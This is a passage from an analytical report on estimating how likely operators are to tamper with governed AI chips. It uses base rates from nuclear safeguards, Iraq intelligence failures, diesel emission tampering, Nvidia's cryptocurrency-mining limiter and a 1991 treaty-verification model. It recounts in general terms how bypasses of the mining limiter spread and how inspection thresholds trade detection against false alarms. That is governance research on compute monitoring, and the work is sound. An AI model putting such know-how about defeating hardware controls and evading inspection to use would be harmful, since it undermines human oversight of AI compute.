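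The IAEA counts 99 of the 183 states with a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most inspections in countries that have little or no nuclear material to divert. All six violators were among the other 84 states, a rate of 7.1%. If those 84 states account for the same share of state-years as of agreements, they have spent a combined total of about 2,750 years under safeguards and were in violation for 3.3% of that time.

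The smallest sensible denominator is the number of states with a known interest in nuclear weapons. Political scientists' lists differ, but about 20 states that came under comprehensive safeguards had explored or sought the bomb at some time. Six violators out of 20 is a rate of about 30%. This rate is partly circular, since Syria is on such lists mainly because it was caught building a reactor. A state that wanted a bomb and hid its interest well would be missing from both the numerator and the denominator.

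| Denominator | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| State-years, counting findings | 7 / 6,000 | 0.12% |
| State-years, counting years in violation | 92 / 6,000 | 1.5% |
| All states with comprehensive agreements | 6 / 183 | 3.3% |
| State-years of substantial programmes, counting years in violation | 92 / 2,750 | 3.3% |
| States with substantial programmes | 6 / 84 | 7.1% |
| States with a known weapons interest | 6 / 20 | 30% |

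The highest rate is about 250 times the lowest, and almost the same few cases produced both.

### The denominator for large AI clusters

The 84 states with substantial programmes are the best match for operators of large AI clusters. A company with a few dozen chips is more like a small-quantities state because it would gain little by breaking the rules, while an operator with 50,000 chips could gain enough to make hiding a violation worthwhile. A verifier can also see the size of a cluster, but would have to guess which operators have the equivalent of a weapons interest. For an alarm on a particular day, the matching rate is therefore the 3.3% of time these states spent in violation. This rate is per operator, and the rate per chip would be far lower.

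The 3.3% depends on how long violations last. The seven violations lasted 13 years on average, because building an enrichment plant is slow. An operator that wanted to hide a single training run might tamper with its chips for a year or less. If operators began cheating as often as these states did but stopped after a year, about 0.25% of them would be cheating on a given day.

The nuclear cases also involved a different kind of violation from chip tampering. UNIDIR lists interference with safeguards equipment as one form of non-compliance, but none of the seven findings rested on a state secretly defeating a seal or camera. The violators mostly worked in places where the IAEA had no equipment. The closest parallel is an operator that leaves its governed chips alone and runs undeclared ones in another building. In the earlier decomposition, the 3.3% is evidence about how many operators want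 to evade, and the absence of tampering is weak evidence that few evaders choose to tamper. It is weak because, with only six states, there would be a 12% chance that none had tampered even if 30% of evading states preferred to.

### Violations nobody found

The count includes only discovered violations. Roberts examined the four best-known illicit programmes, in Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya, and concluded that the IAEA itself had detected only North Korea's, with help from American satellite images. In all four countries the agency appeared to be meeting its targets for timely detection.

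In 1990, at least three of the roughly 78 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, or about 4%, were cheating, but an analyst using the official record would have put the rate at zero. The three were Iraq, Iran and Libya, which were all running undeclared programmes by then, and the figure of 78 comes from the straight-line estimate. Findlay (2015) notes in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* that the agency's staff reported a specific verification problem to the Board only once in its first 34 years. That report, in 1981, concerned reactors in India and Pakistan where the agency could no longer rule out diversion.

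States can keep a secret even when they are under suspicion. The IAEA had been investigating Syria since 2008 when, in 2026, the country's new government told it about a store of nuclear material left by the Assad family's regime. Inspectors found around 73 tonnes of uranium metal, most of it in fuel rods (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*).

The fall of a government works a little like a random audit, because the new leaders have less reason to protect the old ones' secrets. Communist governments fell in six of the Soviet Union's European allies in 1989 and 1990, and only Romania's new government reported a breach of safeguards, which was small. Six countries are too few to establish a rate, but they offer no sign of a large number of hidden violators among ordinary members. If inspectors, spies, exiles and new governments have together exposed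 half of all violators, the true number is 12, or 14% of the states with substantial programmes. To get a rate above 70%, an analyst would have to assume that they had exposed only a tenth.

### Reluctant and disputed findings

The governments on the IAEA's Board dislike accusing one another. South Korea disclosed in 2004 that its scientists had enriched uranium without reporting it, and Egypt also failed to report nuclear material and experiments. The Board treated both cases as matters of serious concern but did not report either to the Security Council. Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, called both cases "clear violations". The Board did report Romania and Libya to the Council, but only "for information purposes", because both had already corrected their violations.

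The numerator could therefore be four, six or eight. UNIDIR counts eight breaches that reached the Board and four states that the Board found non-compliant in the full sense. Among states with substantial programmes, the rate ranges from 4.8% to 9.5%. Political reluctance changes the rate by only a factor of two, much less than the choice of denominator does.

A formal finding of non-compliance can be delayed for years. In 2003 the IAEA's staff reported Iran's "failures to report" but avoided the word "non-compliance", which the agency's Board of Governors did not use until 2005. After its 2025 finding, the Board repeatedly put off reporting Iran to the Security Council for 15 months, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). A verifier that updated its estimates only on formal findings would be working with old data.

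Some findings may also be false, but a split vote is a poor guide to whether they are. In September 2026, 23 countries voted to report Iran, three voted against and eight abstained (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). China, Russia and Iran said that the decision "lacks a legal basis". Findlay shows that support fell steadily across four such resolutions, from Iraq in 1991 to Syria in 2011. The Syrian resolution was the most contested of the four, yet in 2026 the agency confirmed that the bombed building was "very likely" a reactor. No later evidence has overturned any of the findings against the other five states either.

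A finding of non-compliance doesn't always mean that a state was seeking a bomb, though. VeSPoTec's *New Perspectives on Nuclear Verification* points out that neither the treaty nor the safeguards agreements define non-compliance. Carlson explains that the Board may act when the agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons, so inspectors don't have to find a weapon. He takes the usual standard of proof to be the balance of probabilities. Refusing to cooperate can therefore be enough for a finding, as it was for an unfavourable rating in the State Department's checks on arms exports. A chip verifier that uses this rate should decide whether an operator that turns inspectors away counts as a tamperer.

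### States that sign what they already intend to obey

In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom published the best-known argument against taking compliance rates at face value. Abram and Antonia Chayes had argued that states generally keep their agreements, and that most breaches come from vague wording or a lack of administrative capacity. Downs and his colleagues replied that a high compliance rate may only show that a treaty requires little. They measured the "depth" of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States gain more by cheating on deeper agreements, so stronger punishment is needed to stop them. States that foresee this tend to sign shallow agreements and comply with them.

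NPT membership fits the argument quite well. India, Israel and Pakistan refused to join, and all three built nuclear weapons. Most of the states that joined probably never intended to build them. Suppose that one member in ten would have sought a bomb without the treaty, and that all six violators came from this group. The violation rate of 3.3% among all members would then correspond to 33% among the members that the treaty constrained.

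None of UNIDIR's eight states had an Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access, in force at the time of its breach, whereas 138 of the 183 states have one today. The wider access may deter cheating, or states with something to hide may decline to sign, and it is hard to separate the two effects. The comparison is also weakened because the IAEA did not adopt the model text until 1997, after the Iraqi, Romanian and North Korean cases.

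Other scholars have tried to separate the two effects statistically. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain payments were less likely to restrict them later. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that those governments had differed from the others before they signed. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared signatories with similar non-signatories and still found an effect. For the NPT itself, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu modelled the decision to join and concluded in 2016 that membership makes states less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. All of these studies depend on measuring the right differences between joiners and the rest, and a government's private intentions are the hardest to measure.

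If Fuhrmann and Lupu are right, the low rate of cheating is partly a product of the treaty and its inspections, and a chip agreement with weaker checks would probably have a higher rate. If Downs and his colleagues are right, the rate depends on who is bound. A chip treaty that governments joined freely would attract those already willing to comply, as the NPT did. Under export rules, however, a foreign buyer has to accept the mechanism to get American chips. The neoclouds that Nvidia intends to force into its tracking scheme are closer to the constrained tenth of NPT members than to the average member, so a verifier should start with a prior above 3.3% for them.

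### Two Soviet violations

The Biological Weapons Convention offers a rough check. The Soviet Union joined it in 1975 and secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the programme in 1992. The convention has no inspectorate, so dividing formal findings by the number of members would have given a cheating rate of zero throughout its largest known violation.

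The second case was an enormous Soviet radar that was impossible to hide. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. In 1983 American satellites spotted the radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking satellites and did not admit the violation until 1989. Since the treaty had two parties, one could call this a violation rate of 50%, though a sample of two deserves little weight.

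The difference in how easily the violations can be detected is more useful than either rate. A hidden data centre resembles the radar, because it is large and draws a lot of power, while altered software on a chip is more like a germ laboratory, which looks ordinary from outside. Finding few cases of software tampering would therefore be much weaker evidence of honesty than finding few secret data centres.

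### Iraq before 1991

Iraq is the clearest example of how a prior can mislead a verifier, because the errors there went in both directions. Through the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited the declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear site, and reported nothing wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraqi scientists had been secretly enriching uranium and carrying out reprocessing experiments in buildings at the same site that the safeguards agreements did not cover.

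Roberts explains that the agency at the time saw its job as verifying only what states had declared. In practice, it gave undeclared work a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise under Bayes' rule. The assumption also kept inspectors from finding clues, since they had no reason to ask about the other buildings. American intelligence agencies had also underestimated the programme.

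### Iraq in 2002

In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear question. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which the United States set up to look for the weapons, found no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had not restarted it.

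The official inquiries attributed much of this failure to the analysts' prior. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2004 that analysts had shared a presumption that Iraq had active programmes, and had read ambiguous evidence as proof of them. In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found that analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof by demanding evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons. It also found that they had been determined not to underestimate Iraq's programmes again, as they had before 1991. In Britain, Lord Butler's review described a similar drift towards worst-case estimates after the earlier underestimate.

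IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and by March 2003 they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Suppose, for illustration, that they would have missed a real programme 40% of the time, so that finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.4. An analyst who had put the probability of a programme at 90% should then have lowered it to 78%, and one who had put it at 50% should have lowered it to 29%. But an analyst who believed that Iraq could hide anything would expect inspectors to find nothing whether or not a programme existed, so the ratio would be 1 and an estimate of 90% would not change.

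Analysts also counted their prior twice. Iraq had bought high-strength aluminium tubes that suited ordinary artillery rockets, but most agencies judged that they were for uranium centrifuges, largely because analysts already believed Iraq had a nuclear programme. The analysts then cited the tubes as evidence of that programme.

Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied the failure for the CIA, disagreed with the inquiries about how much difference better methods would have made. In a 2006 article and in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he argued that the conclusion had been wrong but reasonable. Iraq had cheated before, it had obstructed inspectors for years, and it had given up enormous oil revenue under sanctions that full cooperation might have ended. The true explanation, that Saddam Hussein had got rid of the weapons but wanted Iran to think he might still have them, seemed far-fetched.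 Jervis thought that careful analysts would have been less certain but would still have considered the weapons likely. In his view, the analysts' main mistake was failing to notice that their confidence came much more from the plausibility of the story than from specific reports.

Jervis's account is more convincing but less reassuring, because it implies that a verifier could follow good procedure and still accuse an innocent operator. The verifier can record its prior separately from the evidence, so that reviewers can see how much each contributed to the decision. It should also decide before an inspection how much a clean result would lower its estimate of the probability of tampering.

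A past violation deserves some weight, but less than analysts gave Iraq's. North Korea left the treaty and never returned to compliance. Of the other five violators, the Board has found only Iran in non-compliance a second time. That 20% rate is about six times the 3.3% for all states with comprehensive agreements, but it rests on a single case. Romania has had the agency's highest assurance every year since 2004, according to UNIDIR. New governments settled the Romanian and Syrian cases, so a verifier might lower its prior for an operator whose owners or managers have been replaced.

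### How the IAEA avoids naming a prior

After failing to detect Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, the IAEA gradually moved from judging each facility to judging each state as a whole. It could have estimated how likely each government was to cheat, but no member wants to be given an official probability of cheating, so the agency instead estimates how quickly a state could get material for a bomb if it tried.

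Staff at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) begin with acquisition path analysis, listing every technical route from a state's existing facilities and skills to enough material for one weapon. They estimate how long each route would take, using standard times for a model secret plant that experts from member states helped to define. A route of two years or less is "near term", one of two to five years is "medium term", and anything longer is "long term". The staff set higher detection goals for short routes and those involving the most sensitive material, then choose the inspections needed to meet the goals. By mid-2025 the agency had applied the current version of this procedure to 45 states.

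The expected harm from a route depends on how likely the state is to try it, as well as on how fast and dangerous the route is. The procedure never mentions intent and leaves out this likelihood, so the agency in effect uses a flat prior that treats two states with the same capabilities as equally likely to cheat.

Starting in 2012, Russia led a group of states that objected to the state-level approach. They feared that "state-specific factors" would let IAEA staff treat disfavoured countries more harshly, and that intelligence from rival governments would shape the result. The IAEA issued clarifications in 2013 and 2014 and maintains that standard rules let it "differentiate between States without discrimination". The detailed rules published since then address part of the objection, because two teams given the same facilities should now set similar goals.

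The critics still have a point, because the goals depend partly on the "nature" of the agency's past conclusions about a state, which reflect how that state has behaved. All 45 states in the new procedure already have the agency's broader assurance that all their nuclear material is in peaceful use. The agency had yet to adapt the method for states without this assurance, where a dispute over discrimination is most likely. Roberts sees a risk in rewarding good standing at all. He compares these states to preferred travellers, who face fewer inspections, and warns that a clever state could earn the status and then cheat.

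A flat prior can also misdirect inspections. Herman Nackaerts, then head of the safeguards department, observed in 2011 that the major problems had arisen in states with few nuclear facilities and had involved material that was undeclared or exempt from safeguards. Inspectors who allocate effort by nuclear capability spend much of their time in countries with large civilian industries, none of which is among the six violators. Similarly, a verifier that allocated AI chip inspections by cluster size alone could give too little attention to smaller firms with hidden chips.

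A published rule based on capability would still help a chip verifier decide where to look, and operators would accept it more easily than a ranking by suspicion. The verifier could not use it to interpret an alarm, however. The IAEA does not need an explicit prior at that stage because it sets a tolerable false alarm rate (roughly 5%, according to Roberts), asks the state to explain the alarm, and leaves the final judgement to the Board. Each of the Board's 35 member governments applies its own prior and does not have to disclose it.

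## Tampering with diesel emission controls and graphics-card limits

Tampering with diesel trucks and graphics cards is closer to what a chip verifier worries about than the smuggling and nuclear cases, which provide little evidence about tampering itself. Manufacturers built controls into these devices, and many owners disabled the controls.

### Diesel pickups in the United States

Modern diesel pickups have filters and catalysts that clean the exhaust, and software that monitors them. Some owners remove this equipment to avoid maintenance costs, and others to get more power or better fuel economy. They usually need a "delete tune", software that lets the engine run without the equipment and without a warning light. The Clean Air Act prohibits both removing the equipment and installing the tune.

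*Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), a review by the US Environmental Protection Agency, estimated that owners had removed the emission controls from 557,478 diesel pickups between 2009 and 2019. That is about 15% of the 3.8 million diesel pickups from model year 2003 or later that were registered in 2016.

The EPA estimated the number of tampered trucks from sales records rather than by inspecting a sample of trucks. Its investigators had obtained the records from 26 companies during enforcement cases, and they counted each delete tune as one truck because sellers generally lock a tune to a single vehicle. They had records for 45 of the 57 product lines they knew of. When the records came from a distributor, the EPA guessed whether they covered 25%, 50% or 75% of sales and scaled the number up. Without this scaling, the count is 352,109 trucks, or 9%.

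The agency warns that it was not estimating how common tampering is nationally. It left out the 12 product lines without records, and trucks whose owners changed the software but kept the equipment. If the 12 missing lines sold as well as the others, the rate would be about 19%. Other errors make the estimate too high, since some buyers may never have installed their tune and some trucks altered early in the decade were scrapped by the end of it. The true share for this kind of tampering could plausibly be between 9% and 19%.

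Estimating tampering from sales avoids the targeting problem in the State Department's checks on arms exports. The EPA divided sales by the whole fleet, so its choice of sellers to investigate could make it miss cases but not inflate the rate. If a chip verifier caught someone selling a bypass, it could use the seller's customer list in the same way.

The tampering rate varies widely by state. Using more than 150,000 invoices, the EPA estimated it at 25.6% in North Dakota and 2.7% in California. The rate for the country excluding California works out to 15.8%, about six times California's. California requires diesel pickups to pass an emissions test every two years, while many states don't test them at all. That probably explains much of the gap, though Californians may also have bought from sellers the EPA never investigated.

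### Weaker enforcement since 2025

In 2020 an individual who tampered with a truck risked a civil penalty of up to $4,819, but the federal government mostly pursued manufacturers and sellers. Even their penalties could be small. The Justice Department settled with one company, XDP, for $1,125,000 over more than 27,000 devices, or about $42 each, after reducing the penalty because XDP could not afford more.

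Since then the government has given up criminal prosecution, its strongest threat against tampering. In November 2025 President Trump pardoned a Wyoming mechanic who had served seven months in prison for disabling emission controls. In January 2026 the Justice Department ordered prosecutors to drop all pending criminal cases over the sale of defeat devices, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*. The order could affect more than a dozen cases and more than 20 investigations. DieselNet's *US DOJ will no longer pursue criminal charges* (2026) noted that the department gave no public reason, but CBS News saw an internal memo arguing that such tampering is only a civil offence. The EPA also stopped its criminal investigations. The EPA's count of trucks ends in 2019, before these changes, so the tampering rate today could well be higher.

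In July 2026 the EPA also proposed ending the power cuts that occur when heavy trucks run out of exhaust-cleaning fluid. NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), which seven other groups joined, argue that this would encourage tampering. Under a strict definition, however, recorded tampering could fall while pollution rose, because the owner of a truck that runs normally without the fluid doesn't need a device that sends the engine false signals. The groups had no data on how many truckers would stop using the fluid, so they calculated the damage for both 2% and 20% of trucks.

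### Roadside checks in Europe

European lorries use the same fluid, called AdBlue, and their owners can buy devices that make the engine behave as if the fluid were still flowing. British examiners searched 3,735 lorries at five sites in late 2017 and found such devices on 293 (7.8%), according to the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA)'s *More than 100 lorry operators caught deliberately damaging air quality*. The rate was 20.4% for lorries registered in Northern Ireland, 8.5% for those from Great Britain and 4.9% for foreign ones, according to Auto Express' *One in 13 UK lorries fitted with emissions cheat devices*.

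DVSA examiners normally target the places and vehicles where they expect offences, according to one of the agency's methods documents, so these rates may not hold for the whole fleet either.

The nearest thing to a random sample comes from *Identification of high emitting heavy duty vehicles using Plume Chasing* (Schmidt, Pöhler and colleagues, 2025), which covers 4,969 heavy vehicles in six countries between 2016 and 2023. The researchers drove behind lorries in ordinary traffic and sampled their exhaust, usually for less than a minute. They measured each lorry before any inspector looked at it, so their sample is closer to random than the police's, although it came mainly from motorways. They flagged 16% of lorries in Denmark in 2020 as having suspicious or high emissions, and 41% in Czechia in 2023. In Germany the share fell from 28% in 2019 to 8% in 2023, partly because newer lorries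 had to meet a stricter standard.

Dirty exhaust can come from a fault rather than tampering, so the authorities also stopped and inspected 141 of the flagged lorries. In Denmark they found tampering in 27% of the lorries with high emissions and 10% of those with merely suspicious emissions. Applying these shares to the 16% gives a tampering rate of between 1.6% and 4.3% for all lorries on Danish motorways. In Czechia inspectors found tampering in 38% of the high emitters they stopped in 2022. If that share held for every lorry flagged there in 2023, the overall tampering rate would be about 16%, but this is an upper limit because inspectors found no tampering among lorries with merely suspicious emissions.

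Both figures also depend on the inspectors' skill. In Belgium, less experienced inspectors attributed most of the high emissions to catalysts that had not warmed up. Schmidt and colleagues doubt this explanation because the lorries had been driving long enough to warm up, and a tampered temperature sensor gives the same reading as a cold catalyst.

German police found a much lower rate. They checked about 13,000 lorries in 2018 and found 300 defective systems, or 2.3%, according to AFP's *Germany finds truckers cheating to hide emissions* (2019). They began recording causes in August, and 84 of the next 132 defects were deliberate. If that proportion held all year, 1.5% of the lorries had been tampered with. A year later, the exhaust measurements flagged 28% of lorries on German motorways. Old engines and cold catalysts must account for some of the difference, but the police probably also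 missed many tampered lorries.

Inspectors may have missed some tampering because drivers avoided them. Schmidt and colleagues saw fewer lorries, and a smaller share of high emitters, when inspectors worked from fixed points, probably because drivers warned each other. In Czechia, they flagged 70% of lorries at night and 39% by day, when the police were checking. A briefing by the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), cites an EU assessment that puts the share of vehicles with defective controls or excess emissions at 1% to 45%, depending on the country and how officials check.

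Tachographs, which record how long a driver has been at the wheel, are the closest road equivalent of a meter on a chip. *Manipulating Tachographs On the Rise* (2021), from the traffic police network ROADPOL, reports that police across Europe found 796 manipulated tachographs in one week of February 2021 while checking 240,924 trucks and 88,505 buses. That is 0.24% of vehicles, or 0.33% of trucks if all the cases were in trucks. In an operation the previous October, police found 321 in 206,304 trucks, or 0.16%. ROADPOL attributes the increase to more cheating, but a different mix of countries or better-trained officers could also double a rate this small.

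| Vehicles | Selection | Share tampered with |
|---|---|---|
| US diesel pickups, 2009 to 2019 | Sales records, divided by the fleet | 9% to 19% |
| British lorry checks, 2017 | Roadside checks at five sites | 7.8% |
| Danish motorway lorries, 2020 | Exhaust measured in traffic, then inspection | 1.6% to 4.3% |
| German lorries, 2018 | Police checks | about 1.5% |
| European tachographs, 2021 | Mass police checks | 0.2% to 0.3% |

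### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards that Nvidia had designed for video games. Miners earn cryptocurrency by running enormous numbers of calculations, which these cards do quickly. Nvidia wrote the software for its new RTX 3060 to detect Ethereum mining and slow it by about half, according to Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*. The limit did not affect games. It was Nvidia's commercial decision, so a miner who got around it risked no government penalty.

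Before the RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February, Nvidia promised that a secure link between the software, the chip and its firmware would stop anyone from removing the limit. *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* recounts this promise and early claims of a modification that restored full speed. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reported that in March Nvidia itself accidentally released a driver (the software that operates the card) that lifted the limit in some configurations.

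The limit had lasted less than a month. Nvidia could not take back the copies of the faulty driver that people had downloaded, so it made a new limit for cards shipped from mid-May and stopped those cards from working with that driver, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*. People who already had a card could keep the faulty driver and go on mining.

Nvidia then put the new limit on most of its other gaming cards. It held for about three months, until the developers of NBMiner, a popular mining program, released a version in August 2021 that recovered roughly 70% of full speed. The mining company NiceHash released the first complete bypass in May 2022, and NBMiner's developers followed within days. A supposed full bypass that had circulated in February 2022 turned out to be malware, so a verifier should not assume that every advertised bypass works.

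The bypasses spread as updates to programs that miners already used. No reliable public count exists of how many cards ran them. Almost every miner with a limited card had a reason to install the update and gamers had none, so uptake was probably very high among miners and close to zero among everyone else. If miners owned a tenth of the limited cards, the tampering rate across all cards could have risen from almost zero to nearly 10% within weeks. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, four months after the full bypass appeared, which removed the reason to tamper.

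### What drives the rates

Tampering is profitable if the gain exceeds the price of the bypass plus the expected penalty. Game theorists have formalised this comparison for arms control. For a European lorry, it strongly favours tampering. AFP reported that a bypass device cost around €100. A long-distance lorry might burn 36,000 litres of diesel a year and use a twentieth as much AdBlue, which costs €900 at 50 cents a litre. The device would therefore pay for itself in about six weeks. AFP also cites a newspaper's claim that cheating saves up to a third of a lorry's running costs. That is hard to believe from AdBlue savings alone, though owners also save on repairs.

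The British penalty did little to change this. Drivers and operators caught by examiners had ten days to repair the lorry, and faced a £300 fine only if they did not. Even a guaranteed £300 fine every year would have cost less than the fluid. With such weak penalties, it's a little surprising that the rate was only 7.8%. Some owners presumably obey the law anyway or worry about their operating licence, and a model based only on money would not account for them.

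Schmidt and colleagues explain that owners often tamper with emission controls after a part fails, so that they can keep driving without repairing it. Similarly, if faults in an offline licensing system shut down honest operators' chips, some of those operators would look for a bypass. A verifier that assumed faults and tampering were unrelated would therefore underestimate the tampering rate.

### Why a copyable bypass makes the rate jump

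Diesel tampering built up slowly because someone had to buy a tune and alter the hardware for each truck. The EPA's total averages about 50,000 trucks a year, or 1.3% of the fleet. Sellers also slowed the spread by locking each tune to one vehicle so that every customer had to pay. NBMiner's developers had no such reason to restrict copies. Once they had found a workaround for one card, every miner with a similar card could download it, and the tampering rate could rise as fast as people updated their software.

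For governed chips, this means that the prior depends heavily on whether a working bypass is in circulation. Suppose, as in the earlier smuggling estimate, that smugglers would move 3% of the world's AI computing capacity if nothing stopped them. Perhaps 2% of them would tamper if each had to develop a bypass, and perhaps 50% would if they could all download one. The tampering rate would then rise from 0.06% to 1.5% soon after the bypass became available, with no change in anyone's motives.

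A verifier that thinks there is a 20% chance that a bypass is already circulating should use the weighted average of the priors with and without a bypass, which is about 0.35%. But that average is far from the right prior whether or not a bypass is circulating. The gap is visible when calculating the probability that an alarm is real for the check from the first worked example, which has a likelihood ratio of 184.

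| What the verifier knows | Prior | Probability that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| No bypass is circulating | 0.06% | 10% |
| 20% chance that one is | 0.35% | 39% |
| A bypass is circulating | 1.5% | 74% |

It may therefore be worth more to watch the places where people sell or share bypasses than to refine an estimate of operators' honesty.

Tampering is 25 times as common if a bypass is circulating, so one confirmed case on a randomly chosen chip raises the probability of a circulating bypass from 20% to 86%. The prior probability of tampering on other operators' uninspected chips then rises from 0.35% to about 1.3%. Inspectors should find out how the operator did it, because most of that increase disappears if the method works only at one site.

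A manufacturer can also suddenly lower the tampering rate by releasing a fix, but only for chips that accept it. Nvidia's new limit did not apply to cards it had already sold. After a bypass appears, a verifier may need separate priors for old and new chips.

### From trucks to AI data centres

The 15% rate for pickups is a poor prior for data centres because emission controls burden every truck owner, while a location check would barely affect an honest operator. Most operators would have no reason to defeat the check, so the estimate should be well below the diesel rates. The mining limit is a better model here because it affected miners but not gamers. A meter would be more like the diesel controls if it slowed the chip down or exposed business secrets.

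Data centres also have few owners, which makes them easier to monitor. California's pickups suggest that regular testing might cut tampering by roughly a factor of six, and a verifier could check a few hundred operators far more often than every two years. This lowers the estimate further. But with so few owners, a single large operator's decision could double the rate.

AI chip operators also have more to lose than hauliers. A haulier who ignored a repair order risked a £300 fine, while a cloud company could lose its supply of Nvidia chips and go out of business as a result. This lowers the estimated probability of tampering by established companies, but has little effect on the estimate for a shell company that exists to make one purchase or a firm that Nvidia has already cut off.

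The gain per chip, by contrast, is a reason to expect more tampering with AI chips. At the Chinese grey-market prices cited earlier, an eight-chip Nvidia server carries a premium of at least $1.5 million, or nearly $190,000 per chip. In 2021, full-speed mining might have earned a graphics card's owner an extra dollar or two a day. An operator with a thousand chips to move could afford to pay a team of specialists to develop a bypass that no truck owner would finance.

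Government help also raises the estimate, because a state can pay for expertise and protect a company from punishment at home. But an intelligence agency that found a bypass would probably keep it secret, since the manufacturer would fix the weakness once it knew. Government help is therefore more likely to lead to hidden tampering by a few favoured operators, which a search of online marketplaces would not find, than to a sudden rise in tampering everywhere.

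These differences apply to different operators, so they don't simply cancel out. A prior well below Denmark's 1.6% to 4.3% seems right for an established cloud company under a location check, even when counted per operator. Those rates are probably too low for a company with a strong reason to move its chips. The mining limit suggests that most such companies would tamper once a cheap and complete bypass was available, unless they expected to be caught.

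## Estimating cheating from incentives: a 1991 arms-control model

The rates from smuggling, nuclear treaties and diesel trucks reflect other people's decisions about other rules. An analyst can instead ask whether the chip operator would gain from tampering. Arms-control researchers built models of this kind at the end of the Cold War, when American officials were trying to judge how far to trust the Soviet Union.

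### Three types of treaty partner

*Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) models a treaty that limits the size of underground nuclear tests. Weissenberger worked at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. In the model, an inspector measures each test and accuses the other state if the reading exceeds an alarm threshold. The measurements are imprecise, so a lower threshold catches more violations but produces more false alarms.

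The inspector does not know what the other state wants, so it assigns a probability to each of three types of state. A complier keeps the treaty and a violator breaks it, regardless of how strong the inspections are. A deterrable state would prefer to break the treaty but keeps it if the inspector is likely enough to notice a violation.

These probabilities determine the prior. Suppose the inspector thinks there is a 1% chance that the state is a violator and a 20% chance that it is deterrable. The prior probability of a violation is then 1% if the inspections deter the deterrable type, and 21% if they don't.

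Each test has one of four outcomes. The inspector's payoffs below come from Weissenberger's worked example. He only ranked the deterrable state's payoffs, so the last column uses invented numbers that follow his ranking.

| Outcome | Inspector's payoff | Deterrable state's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| State complies, no accusation | 1 | 0.65 |
| State complies, false accusation | 0.7 | 0 |
| State violates, accusation | 0.3 | 0.2 |
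| State violates, no accusation | 0 | 1 |

The state prefers a correct accusation to a false one because a violation keeps some military value even after it comes to light. It complies if complying has the higher expected payoff:

0.65 × y + 0 × (1 − y) > 0.2 × x + 1 × (1 − x)

Here x is the detection probability, and y is the probability that the inspector accepts a compliant test, which is 1 minus the false alarm rate. False alarms weaken deterrence, because a state that expects an accusation anyway has less to gain from complying.

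### When to deter and when to follow the prior

The inspector can't choose x and y separately because both depend on the threshold. In Weissenberger's example they lie on the curve x² + y² = 1, which describes rather poor instruments. To detect 60% of violations, the inspector must accept a false alarm rate of 20%.

At that point, complying and violating are both worth 0.52 to the deterrable state, and a slightly lower threshold makes it comply. If the inspector lowered the threshold enough to push the false alarm rate above 58%, the state would go back to violating.

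Suppose there are no violators, and the state is deterrable with probability p and otherwise a complier. An inspector who sets the threshold to deter gets an expected payoff of 0.94, because the state complies whichever type it is and only the false alarms cost anything. The alternative is to give up on deterrence and accept that a deterrable state will violate. The inspector then picks the threshold that maximises

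p × 0.3x + (1 − p) × (0.7 + 0.3y)

For this curve and these payoffs, the best threshold is where x/y = p/(1 − p). If p is 20%, the ratio is 0.25, which gives a detection probability of 24% and a false alarm rate of 3%.

| Probability of the deterrable type | Purpose of the threshold | Detection probability | False alarm rate | Inspector's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Deter | 60% | 20% | 0.940 |
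| 5% | Follow the prior | 5% | 0.1% | 0.950 |
| 20% | Deter | 60% | 20% | 0.940 |
| 20% | Follow the prior | 24% | 3% | 0.807 |

With these numbers, the inspector should deter if the probability of the deterrable type is above about 6%, and follow the prior otherwise. At 5%, following the prior is barely better than never accusing anyone, which has a payoff of 0.95. Weissenberger observed that verification matters less as compliance becomes more certain.

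The crossover would be much lower with better instruments. With these payoffs, deterrence is better than no verification once p exceeds 0.3 times the false alarm rate that deterrence requires. A 20% false alarm rate gives the 6% above. The check from the first worked example has a false alarm rate of 0.5%. If it were good enough to deter cheating, it would be worth having even if only 0.15% of operators were deterrable.

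The threshold also changes the prior, even when the inspector's opinion of the state stays the same. If the deterrable type has a probability of 20%, the prior probability of cheating is zero under the threshold that deters it and 20% under the one that doesn't.

### When tampering pays

For an AI chip operator, the comparison can be made in dollars. An operator that cares only about money tampers if

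gain > cost of the bypass + expected penalty

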